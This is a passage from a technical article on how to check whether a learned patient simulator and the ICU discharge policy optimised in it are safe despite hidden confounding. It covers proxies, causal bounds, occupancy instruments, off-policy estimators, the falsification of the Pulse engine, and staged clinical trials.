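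Kim and colleagues estimated the value of doctors' extra information in decisions on whether to admit emergency patients to intensive care, using data from more than 190,000 hospital stays at 15 American hospitals. In a simulated unit with 21 beds, a policy optimised on recorded information saved about $1.9 million a year compared with estimated current practice. It did worse than doctors on some outcomes because they also used information missing from the data. A policy that used both kinds of information improved every outcome and more than tripled the benefit. Admission and discharge depend on different considerations, so these figures do not apply directly to discharge, but they suggest that a policy which ignores the doctor's impression may miss most of the possible gain.

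In the two-state example, recording frailty would show that no frail patient had ever been discharged while still recovering, so the 40% risk could not yet be estimated. This would still be much better than hidden confounding, because an analyst who counted the matching discharges would see the lack of support and know not to trust the model for frail patients.

### Proxy variables

If nobody recorded the factor itself, an analyst may be able to use proxies, which are recorded variables that reflect it imperfectly. Suppose nurses note poor mobility in 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones, and doctors discharge all the robust patients and one in ten frail patients. Among the discharged patients, discharge fails for 18.6% of those with poor mobility and 10.7% of those with good mobility. From the 80% and 20% figures, the analyst can work out that frail patients make up 28.6% of the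 poor-mobility group and 2.4% of the good-mobility group. Together with the failure rates, these shares imply a risk of 10% for robust patients and 40% for frail ones, which gives the correct average of 25% for the whole state.

In practice the analyst doesn't know how accurate the proxy is, and needs a second proxy to find out. Mobility must also have no influence of its own on the discharge decision or the outcome. If doctors never discharge frail patients, the method fails, because data on mobility can't show what would have happened to those patients after discharge.

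Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use a patient's previous and current readings as the two proxies. In their simulated ICU, this reduced the rollout error from the second hour on. The resulting policy earned about 1.4% more reward than one based on the ordinary model, which is a small gain for a simulation designed to contain confounding.

The method requires the hidden factor to persist, so that earlier readings carry information about it. Frailty persists, but a doctor's worry about a sudden change in breathing may not. The method also requires certain probability matrices to be invertible. One of these links the observed conditions to every combination of condition and risk profile. The simulated ICU has four conditions and eight combinations, so this matrix is not square and cannot have the inverse that the proof uses. The simulation therefore shows at most that the method can help as an approximation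 when its assumptions fail.

### Bounds on the hidden difference

An analyst who cannot remove confounding can still ask how much of it would be needed to change the decision. In the two-state example, half of the patients left, with a recorded failure rate of 10%. The records don't show what would have happened to the other half if they had left at the same point. If their risk would have been $r$, the average risk for the whole state is $(0.10+r)/2$.

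With no assumption about $r$, the average could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, and the cost of discharging everyone could be anywhere from 2.85 to 31.35. The cost of waiting is 7.06, which falls within that range, so the data alone cannot show which decision has the lower cost.

Immediate discharge is better than waiting only if the average risk is below 12.4%, which requires $r$ to be below about 14.8%. The policy is wrong if the patients whom doctors held back were about one and a half times as likely to fail as those they let go. Most doctors would consider a difference of that size very likely, since they held those patients back for a reason. This calculation takes a few minutes and would be enough to reject the harmful policy, though it cannot establish the true risk.

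The same check is harder in a learned simulator, because hidden factors could affect every half-day of a rollout as well as the outcome after discharge. Setting wide limits on their influence at each step may leave it unclear whether any policy is better or worse than the doctors' own. Narrow limits give a clear answer, but researchers have to justify them from clinical knowledge.

### Full units as natural experiments

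When an intensive-care unit fills up, doctors may send a patient to the ward a day earlier than they otherwise would. Economists use the term "instrument" for a factor like this, which changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Comparing patients from crowded and quiet days could then show the effect of earlier discharge, even if the records omit frailty.

The simplest estimate divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in timing. Suppose discharge fails for 9.0% of patients on crowded days and 8.5% on quiet days, and patients on crowded days leave six hours earlier on average. Dividing 0.5 percentage points by 0.25 days gives an estimated increase in failed discharges of 2 percentage points for leaving a day earlier.

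Kc and Terwiesch (2012), in *An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, found that high occupancy made doctors more likely to discharge patients early, which made those patients more likely to return. Discharging less severely ill patients early freed capacity, but severely ill patients came back often enough to reduce the unit's capacity at its busiest times. A discharge policy that applied the average effect to everyone would therefore be wrong for both groups.

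Research on American units found a smaller effect. Pierson's *Effects of ICU Capacity Strain on Patient Outcomes and ICU Discharge Timing* summarises data from 155 ICUs over eight years. Patients who left on the most strained days had stayed about six hours less than those who left on the least strained days, and their odds of readmission to the unit were about 1% higher, but they did no worse on the other outcomes.

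This might mean that doctors can safely discharge many patients a few hours earlier, or that crowding mainly shortens the wait for a ward bed after the doctor has decided to discharge. In MIMIC-III, the median wait between that decision and departure was about six and a half hours, so faster transfers could account for the whole difference. In that case, the comparison would not measure the danger of deciding too soon.

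Outside intensive care, Blom, Erwander and colleagues (2015) found in *The probability of readmission within 30 days of hospital discharge* that patients who went home when the hospital was fuller were readmitted more often. Premature discharge could explain this, but so could hurried planning or overworked staff.

### When occupancy fails as an instrument

The method gives a wrong answer if crowding harms patients directly. In the invented example, suppose that crowding raises failures by half a percentage point because ward nurses have too many patients, and that earlier discharge is harmless. The calculation would still show earlier discharge raising failures by 2 percentage points per day. Crowding changes discharge timing by only a quarter of a day, and dividing by a quarter multiplies any direct effect by four.

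Strain on a unit could realistically harm patients directly. In *Mortality among Patients Admitted to Strained Intensive Care Units*, Gabler, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2013) studied 264,401 patients in 155 American units. Pierson reports that those admitted on days of strain were more likely to die in hospital. If a unit stays full for several days, the same patients may receive worse care early in their stay and then leave sooner, and a simple comparison would attribute any harm from both to the early discharge.

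Crowding can also change who is in the unit. In data from 15 Californian hospitals, eligible patients were 9% less likely to be admitted to intensive care when more than 90% of its beds were full, according to JournalFeed's *A Full ICU Doesn’t Change the Dispo*. If doctors turn away the less severe cases, the patients on crowded days will be sicker on average, and earlier discharge will look more dangerous than it is. A full ICU also hastens discharge, while full wards delay it. If both are full, ICU occupancy alone may not indicate which effect is stronger.

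Kim and colleagues criticised earlier studies for using ICU congestion alone as an instrument. They measured the occupancy of every unit that each patient passed through, to separate the effect of a full ICU on the admission decision from the effect of crowding on care. The same approach could help with discharge if the hospital records the occupancy and staffing of the wards, but it cannot correct for strain that nobody measured. Rhee also tried an instrument in the stroke registry, but it violated the condition that it affect outcomes only through treatment, so he treated the result as uninformative.

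Even a valid instrument can be used to estimate the effect only for patients whose discharge time depends on how full the unit is. The estimate would be useful because these are mostly borderline patients, about whom doctors need advice. But it does not cover patients whom doctors would keep however full the unit was, and an optimised policy may discharge some of them too.

MIMIC's shifted dates rule out natural experiments based on crowding, but a hospital with its own dated records could run one and compare the result with its simulator's predictions. If crowding led doctors to discharge certain patients half a day earlier and those patients' failure rate rose by one percentage point, the simulator should predict a similar rise when a program discharges the same kind of patient that much earlier.

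## Whether tests on past data can reveal a dangerous simulator

Few researchers have the dated hospital records needed to check a simulator against the effects of crowding. Most use tests that need only ordinary records. Two faulty models from earlier examples show how much these tests can miss. Both recommend harmful early discharges. In the 400-state model, 36 states looked safe by chance, because their estimated risk of failed discharge averaged 8.5% when the true risk was 25%. In the frailty model, doctors had discharged only robust patients, so the model learned a risk of 10% for a group whose average risk was 25%.

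### Held-out prediction and natural-course simulation

Held-out prediction compares a model's forecasts with the outcomes of patients outside its training data. It can detect overfitting and poor calibration if the evaluator checks the relevant patients. The 400-state model would pass a check across all patients, but 20 new discharges from each of the 36 misleading states would produce about 180 failures, whereas the model predicts 61. An evaluator should therefore check calibration separately among the patients whom the policy would discharge. The frailty model passes even this check, because the held-out discharges also include only robust patients.

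Some of a simulator's accuracy may come from predicting what doctors do. In EHR-MPC, the sepsis system built by Pickard and colleagues, the simulator's top prediction was correct for 54.8% of medication entries but only 27.2% of laboratory results, vital signs and orders. Medications are easier to predict partly because staff give the same drugs repeatedly. A discharge policy replaces the doctors' discharge decisions, so accurate predictions of those decisions are not evidence that the policy is safe. An evaluator should score predictions of patients' readings and outcomes separately from predictions of staff actions.

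Natural-course simulation is a harder test because the model has to continue from its own outputs, so it can reveal errors that build up over a rollout, such as the missing ICU deaths in Li and colleagues' patient world model. But the simulated doctors make the usual decisions, so the test cannot detect errors in the model's predictions for unusual ones. Simha and colleagues' simulator reproduced overall mortality and still favoured a rule that could send comatose patients to the ward. The frailty model would also pass, because the simulated doctors would discharge half of the recovering patients and 10% of those discharges would fail, as in the records.

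### Replay of recorded courses

In a replay, a program gives the policy each real patient's record step by step and notes where the policy's decisions differ from the doctors'. This shows how often they differ and lets a doctor read those cases. Lejarza and colleagues found in a replay that their policy might discharge patients who improved briefly and later died in hospital.

A replay can also produce evidence of harm that does not depend on the simulator. Suppose a policy would have discharged 200 patients one day earlier than their doctors did, with a predicted failure rate of 5%. If 30 of them died or needed a ventilator during that extra day in the unit, at least 30 of the 200 early discharges (15%) would probably have failed. Confounding does not distort this count, because it covers the same patients the policy would have discharged.

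The count leaves out patients who stayed well only because they were in intensive care. It would therefore not reveal the fault in the frailty model, because the frail patients recover safely in the unit. An evaluator replaying the records would see the policy discharge every patient whom doctors had held back, and ought to be suspicious, but would find no bad outcomes in the records to confirm the suspicion. If the policy keeps a patient longer than the doctors did, the record is useful only up to the real discharge.

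### Importance sampling

Weighted importance sampling, which relies on patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would, estimates the policy's average outcome as

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $G_i$ is the outcome of patient $i$, and $w_i$ is the probability that the new policy would make all the recorded decisions, divided by the probability that doctors would. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) calls this estimator unbiased, but that is true only of the ordinary version, which divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. The weighted version has a bias that shrinks as the number of patients grows, and in exchange its estimates usually vary less.

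Suppose 1,000 patients look well enough to leave and their readings stay the same. Every half-day, doctors discharge 60% of those who remain. A new policy would keep all 1,000 for a fixed time and then discharge them.

| Extra half-days before discharge | Patients whose care matches the policy | Standard error, if 10% of discharges fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1.2 points |
| 1 | 240 | 1.9 points |
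| 2 | 96 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 38 | 4.9 points |
| 4 | 15 | 7.7 points |

A delay of two days leaves 15 of 1,000 patients, of whom one or two would have a failed discharge. These 15 have equal weights. When weights differ, the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate of similar precision. If one of the 15 had 20 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size would be 2.8.

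The 15 patients are also unusual because they looked well but their doctors still kept them for two days. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) explains that standard off-policy estimators assume the data include all the information doctors used in their decisions. The frailty model violates this assumption without producing a statistical warning. Half of the recorded patients match the policy of discharging everyone immediately, and these patients all have the same weight. With 1,000 recorded patients, the effective sample size is 500 and the estimated risk is 10%. By contrast, importance sampling on new patients would expose the 400-state model, because about a quarter of the matching discharges would fail.

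Analysts often limit very large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds bias. Pickard and colleagues cap the ratio for each decision at 10, but the product over three decisions can still reach 1,000. They also evaluate a randomised version of their policy. The real controller always picks the treatment with the best score, while the version in the off-policy test picks at random, with higher probabilities for better-scoring treatments. If the scores were predicted risks of death, a treatment with a risk ten percentage points lower than each of the three alternatives would have a 29% chance of being picked. Randomising the policy makes the weights less extreme, but the estimate no longer describes the controller that a hospital would use.

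The estimate is not fully independent of the simulator either. Pickard and colleagues calculate the weights by predicting the doctors' choices from the simulator's internal summaries of patients. If those summaries leave out something that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes, the weights will be wrong too.

### Model-based off-policy evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids importance weights by learning how good each action would be if the new policy made all later decisions. For every recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$, it updates its estimate by

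$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $a'$ is the action that the new policy $\pi$ would take next. The method can use every patient's record, but it has to extrapolate whenever doctors seldom took $a'$ in similar states.

Researchers can measure the errors of these methods in a simulated hospital, where they know how well a policy really performs. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) did this in two sepsis simulators, one of them a benchmark called ICU-Sepsis. In ICU-Sepsis, the errors of fitted Q evaluation came mainly from bias, while those of ordinary importance sampling came mainly from variance in both simulators. The policy's true survival rate in ICU-Sepsis was 83.3%, but the median estimate from one of the methods was 20.6%. Hidden confounding cannot explain errors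 in ICU-Sepsis, because its states contain everything that determines what happens next.

Doubly robust estimation combines a model with importance weights. For a single decision, each patient contributes

$$\hat Q(x,\pi)+w\,\big(y-\hat Q(x,a)\big)$$

where $\hat Q(x,\pi)$ is the predicted outcome under the new policy, $y$ is the recorded outcome and $w$ is the weight. If a model predicts that 5% of discharges will fail but 10% of the matching ones did, the second term adds the missing five points. With enough data, the result is correct if either the model or the weights are correct. Hidden confounding can make both wrong.

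*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses both methods to evaluate sepsis policies, including one in which a critic helps select treatments. For each policy, it trains three new fitted Q models from different random starting points and averages their predictions. These models are separate from the critic, so the policy cannot benefit from the critic's chance errors. The paper also runs the doubly robust analysis with and without a limit on the weights, which shows how much the conclusion depends on that limit.

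This is a better design than scoring a policy with the model used to choose its actions. But both estimates use the same recorded variables and the same version of each policy, with probabilities restricted to ensure overlap with the doctors' choices. Agreement between them is therefore a useful check on the statistics but reveals little about confounding. The same is true for Wu and colleagues, who evaluate their sepsis agent with two weighted estimators and a doubly robust one.

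### New transition probabilities from held-out patients

Lejarza and colleagues simulate the rest of the stay 100 times when their policy disagrees with the doctors, using transition probabilities counted afresh from the held-out patients. This is a good defence against chance errors. The new counts would show a risk of about 25% in the 36 misleading states of the 400-state model, and the policy would lose its apparent advantage.

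The frailty model would keep its apparent advantage, because the held-out patients went through the same selection by the same doctors. The second model also uses the first model's clusters and 12-hour averages, so it repeats any error they cause.

The test set contains only patients whom doctors discharged alive. According to the published algorithm, the new probabilities come from this same set, so Lejarza and colleagues' correction for hospital deaths would have no deaths to include. In the earlier example of a state with 10 discharges, one readmission and 40 hospital deaths, the risk used for scoring would fall from 82% to 10%. The evaluation would therefore be least reliable for the sickest patients.

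The confidence ranges are also too narrow. The algorithm resamples the patients 2,000 times but estimates the transition probabilities only once, so the ranges leave out the uncertainty in those probabilities. This uncertainty could be large in the many states, out of 400, that have few discharges.

### Two checkpoints of the same model

Pickard and colleagues tried to rule out model exploitation by using different checkpoints, or saved copies of the network, for planning and scoring. The planner used a checkpoint from 40% of the way through training, while a later one simulated the patients and scored the results. EHR-MPC's performance fell modestly, more for mortality than for organ function, but it still did better than the clinicians' policy. Pickard and colleagues conclude that this "rules out the concern" that their method merely exploits a shared model.

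The experiment shows that the advantage does not depend on quirks of the early checkpoint that later training removed. But the later checkpoint came from further training of the earlier one. Both learned from the same patients, with the same architecture and 512-token limit, and the networks that predict organ function and death learned from the same kinds of outcome labels. Any error that later training did not remove would affect both the choice of treatment and its score.

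For example, both checkpoints might have learned to associate a long run of steroid entries with survival. The early one would then recommend steroids, the later one would reward the recommendation, and their agreement would reflect a shared mistake.

An independent evaluator would need a model whose errors have different causes from the simulator's. Retraining from a new random starting point removes only some chance errors, and training a different type of network on the same records keeps the confounding. Data from another hospital help only if its doctors select patients for discharge differently or its records include what the first hospital left out. A good source would be a hospital that records frailty and sometimes discharges borderline patients because it needs their beds.

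The evaluator should also receive the finished policy and test it only once, because if the developers adjust the policy after seeing the score, the evaluator's model becomes part of the training process. Before the test, the evaluator should show that the model predicts the consequences of *changed* discharge decisions, ideally with data from a trial or natural experiment.

### Evaluation in a second simulator

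A second simulator can reveal that a policy works only in the simulator that produced it. But almost any policy may do well in a poor second simulator. The benchmark in *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas) illustrates the problem. It uses data from about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III and has 716 states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Choosing treatments at random in this benchmark gives a survival rate of 78%, the same as the estimated clinicians' policy, while the best possible policy achieves 88%.

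Random treatment does so well partly because the simulator excludes actions that doctors took 20 times or fewer in a given state. If a policy chooses one of these actions, the simulator uses the average effect of the more common ones. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but a discharge simulator built this way would hide the danger of a rare, reckless discharge by giving it the average effect of doctors' usual decisions. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using ICU-Sepsis to guide medical practice.

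Chang and Kuo's ventilator simulator, which uses the recorded transitions of similar patients, could provide a second test of a policy trained in a neural-network simulator such as medDreamer. This test would expose some errors specific to the network. But both simulators draw on MIMIC-IV and eICU, so they may share the same confounding.

A simulator based on physiology provides a more independent test. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates ventilation policies with fitted Q evaluation and then tests them on 98 simulated patients with respiratory failure. Equations for the lungs and gas transport in the blood determine how these patients respond. Their lung stiffness, airway resistance and initial blood gases come from ranges calibrated on patients at Aachen University Hospital.

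In such a simulator, the equations determine how a higher ventilator pressure changes blood oxygen. The effect does not depend on how ill the patients who received high pressure in the records were. A policy that had only learned which patients doctors treat aggressively would therefore gain no advantage. The equations may still be wrong, but probably in different ways from a network trained on records.

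No comparable set of equations exists for discharge. A lung model might show whether a patient's oxygen level would hold with less support, but not whether a night nurse would notice if it fell.

### Refuting a simulator despite confounding

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) defines a simulator as correct if, for every starting condition and every sequence of treatments, its simulated courses have the same distribution as the courses real patients would have under that sequence.

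Past records alone cannot certify that a simulator is safe, because they do not show what would have happened to patients under treatment sequences they did not receive. Two hospitals could have identical records even if a treatment sequence would have helped the patients who did not receive it in one hospital and killed them in the other. Even an infinite number of records would not distinguish the two. Certifying a simulator therefore also requires either an assumption, usually that there is no hidden confounding, or a randomised trial, which makes that assumption true by design.

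Records can nevertheless prove some predictions wrong. Suppose a share $q$ of a group received treatment $a$, with an average outcome of $m$. The rest would have had an unknown average outcome $u$ under the same treatment, so the average for the whole group is $qm+(1-q)u$. If every outcome must lie between $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$, then so must $u$, which gives

$$qm+(1-q)\,y_{\text{lo}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[Y(a)]\;\le\;qm+(1-q)\,y_{\text{up}}$$

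where $Y(a)$ is the outcome a patient would have under $a$. The economist Charles Manski published this bound in 1990. It requires no assumption about why doctors chose the treatment.

Few patients follow any given sequence of treatments over several steps, so $q$ is small and the bound is wide. Cornish and colleagues narrow it by looking at smaller groups, such as patients whose blood pressure would still be low after an hour of treatment $a$. But some patients received a different treatment in that hour, so nobody knows what their blood pressure would have been under $a$.

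The solution is to check each patient's readings only up to the point where the treatment departed from $a$. The resulting group includes everyone who belongs in the intended group, and perhaps some who do not. Patients who received the whole of $a$ and had the right readings appear in both groups. Their share $q$ of the larger, observable group therefore cannot exceed their share $p$ of the intended one. Since $m\ge y_{\text{lo}}$, the true average $Q$ for the intended group satisfies

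$$Q\;\ge\;pm+(1-p)\,y_{\text{lo}}\;\ge\;qm+(1-q)\,y_{\text{lo}}$$

The same argument with $y_{\text{up}}$ gives the upper limit. Everything in the final bound comes from the records. Cornish and colleagues prove that no narrower bound is possible without further assumptions.

For discharge, the outcome can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If doctors discharge 80% of a group at once and 10% of those discharges fail, the failure rate if the whole group were discharged at once must lie between 8% and 28%. A simulator that predicts 5% is wrong, however strong the confounding. In the frailty example, the model's prediction of 10% passes because it falls inside the range of 5% to 55% calculated earlier. Only 15 in 1,000 patients received care that matched the policy of waiting two days, so the range for that policy runs from about 0.2% to 98.6% and excludes almost no predictions.

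The test also has to allow for chance. Cornish and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size but gives wide margins. With 1,000 patients and a 5% error rate, it lowers the 8% limit to 3.7%, so the test would not refute the prediction of 5%. Refuting it would take about 2,050 patients, even if the evaluator knew the simulator's average exactly.

### The Pulse physiology engine

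Cornish and colleagues applied the method to Pulse, an open-source simulator that models the human body with equations. They compared its output with the records of 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III over the first four hours in intensive care. Treatment in each hour was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They used 583 patients to choose what to test and the other 11,094 for the tests. For each treatment sequence tested, they ran Pulse on patients with real starting data, producing 26,115 simulated courses in total.

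The researchers tested 1,442 hypotheses about Pulse's average for a given measurement, group and treatment. Each stated either that the average was not too low or that it was not too high. They rejected 85, with at most a 5% chance of any false rejection.

| Measurement | Hypotheses rejected | Hypotheses tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 24 | 94 |
| Sodium | 21 | 94 |
| Potassium | 13 | 94 |
| Skin temperature | 10 | 86 |
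| Calcium | 5 | 88 |
| Glucose | 5 | 96 |
| Carbon dioxide in arterial blood | 3 | 70 |
| Bicarbonate | 2 | 90 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 | 154 |

Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. Manski's original bound, without the smaller groups, led to only 22 rejections among 690 hypotheses. Calculating the margins with the bootstrap, a less cautious method, raised the number of rejections with the new bound from 85 to 281.

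Comparing Pulse's output directly with the records could have misled the evaluators. Of two bicarbonate examples, the test refuted Pulse only in the one where its averages were closer to those of the patients who had received the treatment. A direct comparison does not account for how patients who received different care might have responded to the treatment.

The results may be weaker evidence about treatment effects than they seem. Pulse accepts a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and two blood pressure readings, but starts the other measurements at default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern measurements that start at these defaults. Pulse's predictions for these patients were still wrong, but wrong starting values could explain many of these errors even if Pulse simulated the response to fluids and vasopressors correctly.

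The test found no error in heart rate or breathing rate, but this does not show that the simulator predicts them accurately, because the bounds may have been too wide to reveal an error. Cornish and colleagues also assume that future patients will respond as past ones did, so a change in the patients or their care could make a result obsolete.

### A testing sequence for a discharge simulator

Before testing, developers should set aside the records of patients they have not used to train or adjust anything, preferably including some from a later period and another hospital. They should also settle on the policy and the criteria for failure, then start with the tests that take the least work.

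| Step | Failure it targets | Result that should stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole sequence on an artificial hospital with a known hidden factor, such as frailty | Tests too weak to detect a dangerous simulator | The tests approve a policy that is known to cause harm |
| Predict outcomes for held-out patients, separately for those whom the policy would discharge | Overfitting and errors that the optimiser has selected | More failures than predicted among the selected patients |
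| Simulate the natural course, with deaths, relapses and ventilator use as well as length of stay | Errors that build up over a rollout | Too few deaths in the unit, or events in an impossible order |
| Replay real courses, and have doctors review the earliest discharges and longest stays | Absurd advice and lack of support | Patients who deteriorated soon after the policy would have discharged them, or almost no matching discharges |
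| Compare predicted failure rates with the causal bounds | Predictions that are wrong whatever the confounding | A prediction outside the bounds, after allowing for chance |
| Estimate the policy's results by importance sampling and a doubly robust method, and report the effective sample size | A benefit that exists only in the simulator | No benefit in recorded outcomes, or an estimate that depends on a handful of patients |
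| Test the policy in a simulator that another team has built from different data | Model exploitation | The advantage over the clinicians' policy disappears |
| Calculate how much worse the patients whom doctors kept would have to be to reverse the advice, and compare with a natural experiment if possible | Hidden confounding | A plausible difference in frailty is enough to make the policy harmful |

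The frailty model would probably reach the last step without a clear failure. At that step, the earlier calculation shows that a plausible difference in frailty would reverse the advice, so the policy should go no further for this group. When a failure affects only one group, developers can make the policy give no advice on those patients and repeat the tests on the restricted version. The repeat tests need new held-out patients because the first set has influenced the design.

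## What evidence from patients would be needed before use

A policy that has passed every test on past data has not yet affected any patient's care. It may fail on the hospital's live data, or doctors may misuse its advice. Some patients discharged early on its advice may die on the ward. A hospital can check for these problems in four stages, starting with the stages that put nobody at risk.

| Stage | Question | When to stop |
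|---|---|---|
| Test on the hospital's own recent records | Does the simulator predict outcomes for these patients and these wards? | More failures than predicted among patients the policy would discharge, or too few matching discharges to judge |
| Silent running, in which the policy receives live data but staff cannot see its advice | Does it work when data arrive late or contain errors? | It repeatedly recommends discharge for patients who still need organ support or who deteriorate within a day |
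| Visible advice, with a doctor making every decision | Do doctors use the advice sensibly, and does it cause obvious harm? | Independent reviewers attribute a death or emergency return to the advice, or doctors accept plainly wrong recommendations |
| Randomised trial | Do patients do better, or at least no worse, when the unit uses the policy? | An independent committee finds an excess of deaths above a limit set in advance |

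Neither silent running nor a replay of old records can show how patients who stayed in the unit and did well would have done on the ward. The third stage provides some evidence about this, though usually too little. If 50 patients leave early on the policy's advice and none dies or returns, the true rate of death or return could still be almost 6%. Only the randomised trial removes confounding.

### Discharge tools compared with doctors

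*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* reviewed 1,263 studies and found that only 25 (2%) had reached clinical integration.

*Man vs. machine* (2019), a prospective study of 937 ICU discharges at the University of Chicago, found that a machine-learning model predicted readmission more accurately than clinicians' intuition. But like the test of Heo and colleagues' model, the study included only patients whom doctors had already decided to discharge.

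In *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 17,852 admissions to predict, every hour, a discharge without death or readmission in the next 72 hours. (These are not the Wu and colleagues who built the sepsis agent.) Using past records, they then compared the model's advice with doctors' decisions at the Cleveland Clinic on 1,986 patient-days in 2020.

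| | Model: keep | Model: discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors kept the patient | 1,590 | 187 |
| Doctors discharged the patient | 120 | 89 |

The model's recommendations matched the doctors' decisions on 84.5% of days, but always recommending that the patient stay in intensive care would have matched on 89.5%. On the 209 days when doctors discharged someone, the model recommended discharge less than half the time.

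Patients discharged when the model recommended against it were about twice as likely to die or return within 72 hours as those it classified as ready. The paper gives this ratio as 2.32 in the summary, 2.23 in the results and 7 in the discussion, and the last figure is outside its 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.9. The paper also describes a Brier score of 0.254 as good calibration. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so 0.254 is slightly worse than the 0.25 that predicting 50% for everybody would score.

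Wu and colleagues report that the model identified patients as ready five to nine hours before doctors did, depending on the threshold. But 178 of the 307 disagreements they reviewed involved patients who left later the same day, so some of the lead probably reflects the timing of ward rounds and transfers. They also attributed 25 disagreements to data errors, involving patients who were still on dialysis, blood-pressure drugs or high levels of oxygen. Running the model silently should catch errors like these before a doctor sees the advice.

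Pacmed Critical estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of readmission or death within seven days if they left the unit now. Two Dutch hospitals, Maasstad and OLVG, have used it since 2023, and two more planned to start in late 2024, according to ICT Health's *Santeon project AI in the ICU enters new phase* (2024). The article gives no patient outcomes. *The Potential Cost-Effectiveness of a Machine Learning Tool* estimates the tool's value using a Markov model of 1,000 hypothetical patients.

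A prospective study of Pacmed Critical began in Amsterdam and Leiden in March 2022. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2022), it was to include 1,500 patients, alternate periods with and without the software, and finish in June 2023. Its main aim was to test whether the software predicted readmission and death better than intensive-care doctors did. It would also count how often the software's advice changed a decision. Searches in December 2026 found no published results.

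The study included only patients whom the treatment team already considered eligible for discharge. Even complete results could therefore show whether the advice prevents some risky discharges, but not whether it can safely identify patients whom doctors had not yet considered for discharge. The registry also lists the study as observational, not randomised.

Leiden researchers have since built a model that sorts patients into five risk groups with short explanations. It was not yet in clinical use in August 2026, according to ICT Health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026). Like the other tools, it predicts risk and leaves doctors to decide when to discharge a patient. None of this evidence comes from testing a policy optimised in a simulator.

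### Insulin advice from a learned patient model

Such a policy has reached patients in diabetes care. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a patient model on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in China. (They are not the team behind MedGym.) The model predicts how a patient's condition and blood glucose will change after each insulin dose. A second network, the policy, chooses doses and learns partly from the patient model's simulated responses. Its training minimises

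$$L=L_{\text{recorded}}+\varepsilon_1L_{\text{simulated}}+\varepsilon_2L_{\text{clinician}}$$

The first term favours doses that led to good glucose levels in real records, and the second does the same for simulated courses. The third penalises differences from the doses doctors chose. The weights $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ set the influence of the last two terms.

The third term makes it harder for the policy to exploit errors in the patient model, but also limits how much the policy can improve on doctors. On held-out patients, the policy's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units. The patient model was fairly inaccurate, with an average error of 2.13 mmol/L in its glucose predictions up to a day ahead, compared with a target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

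The researchers tested the policy in stages much like those in the first table. Specialists compared its doses with those of 15 doctors for 40 past patients, and later reviewed its plans for patients at another hospital. The researchers then connected the system to live records and asked doctors at the bedside to judge its advice.

Finally, 16 patients received doses based on the advice for up to five days. Doctors confirmed each dose and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had a severe episode of low glucose. But there was no control group, and many of these patients would probably have improved anyway because they had come to hospital for glucose control and were eating standard meals. With only 16 patients, the true risk of a severe episode could still be as high as 17% per patient.

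A later randomised trial is stronger evidence for computer advice on insulin. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) assigned 149 hospital patients to an AI system or to senior doctors. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the system met the trial's requirement of being no more than 6 points worse. But the paper cites a different study as the source of the system and does not describe the system as reinforcement learning, so this should not count as a trial of the policy Wang and colleagues built.

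Frost and Harris (2026) point out in *Insulin4RL* that prospective trials of reinforcement learning in medicine remain scarce. In *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management*, Mount Sinai compares one such system, which recommends insulin doses after heart surgery, with past practice and describes its use in the ICU only as a later possibility.

The 2023 study shows that a hospital can introduce a simulator-trained policy gradually and keep its decisions close to those of doctors. But the study is weak evidence about discharge, because staff in the final trial measured glucose seven times a day and could correct a poor dose with the next one.

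### Designing a discharge trial

Large trials of decision support are possible. One covered 21,603 stroke patients in 77 Chinese hospitals and found 27% fewer strokes, heart attacks and related deaths with an AI system, according to BMJ Group's *AI-guided stroke system cut new vascular events by 27%* (2026). In Kenya, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised clinicians who saw 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). A discharge trial should therefore measure patient outcomes, not just expert approval of the decisions.

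A trial would work better if it randomised the order in which each unit has two-month periods with and without the policy's advice. Randomising individual patients would work badly because both groups would use the same beds. If one patient leaves early on the policy's advice, the next patient to get the bed may be in the comparison group.

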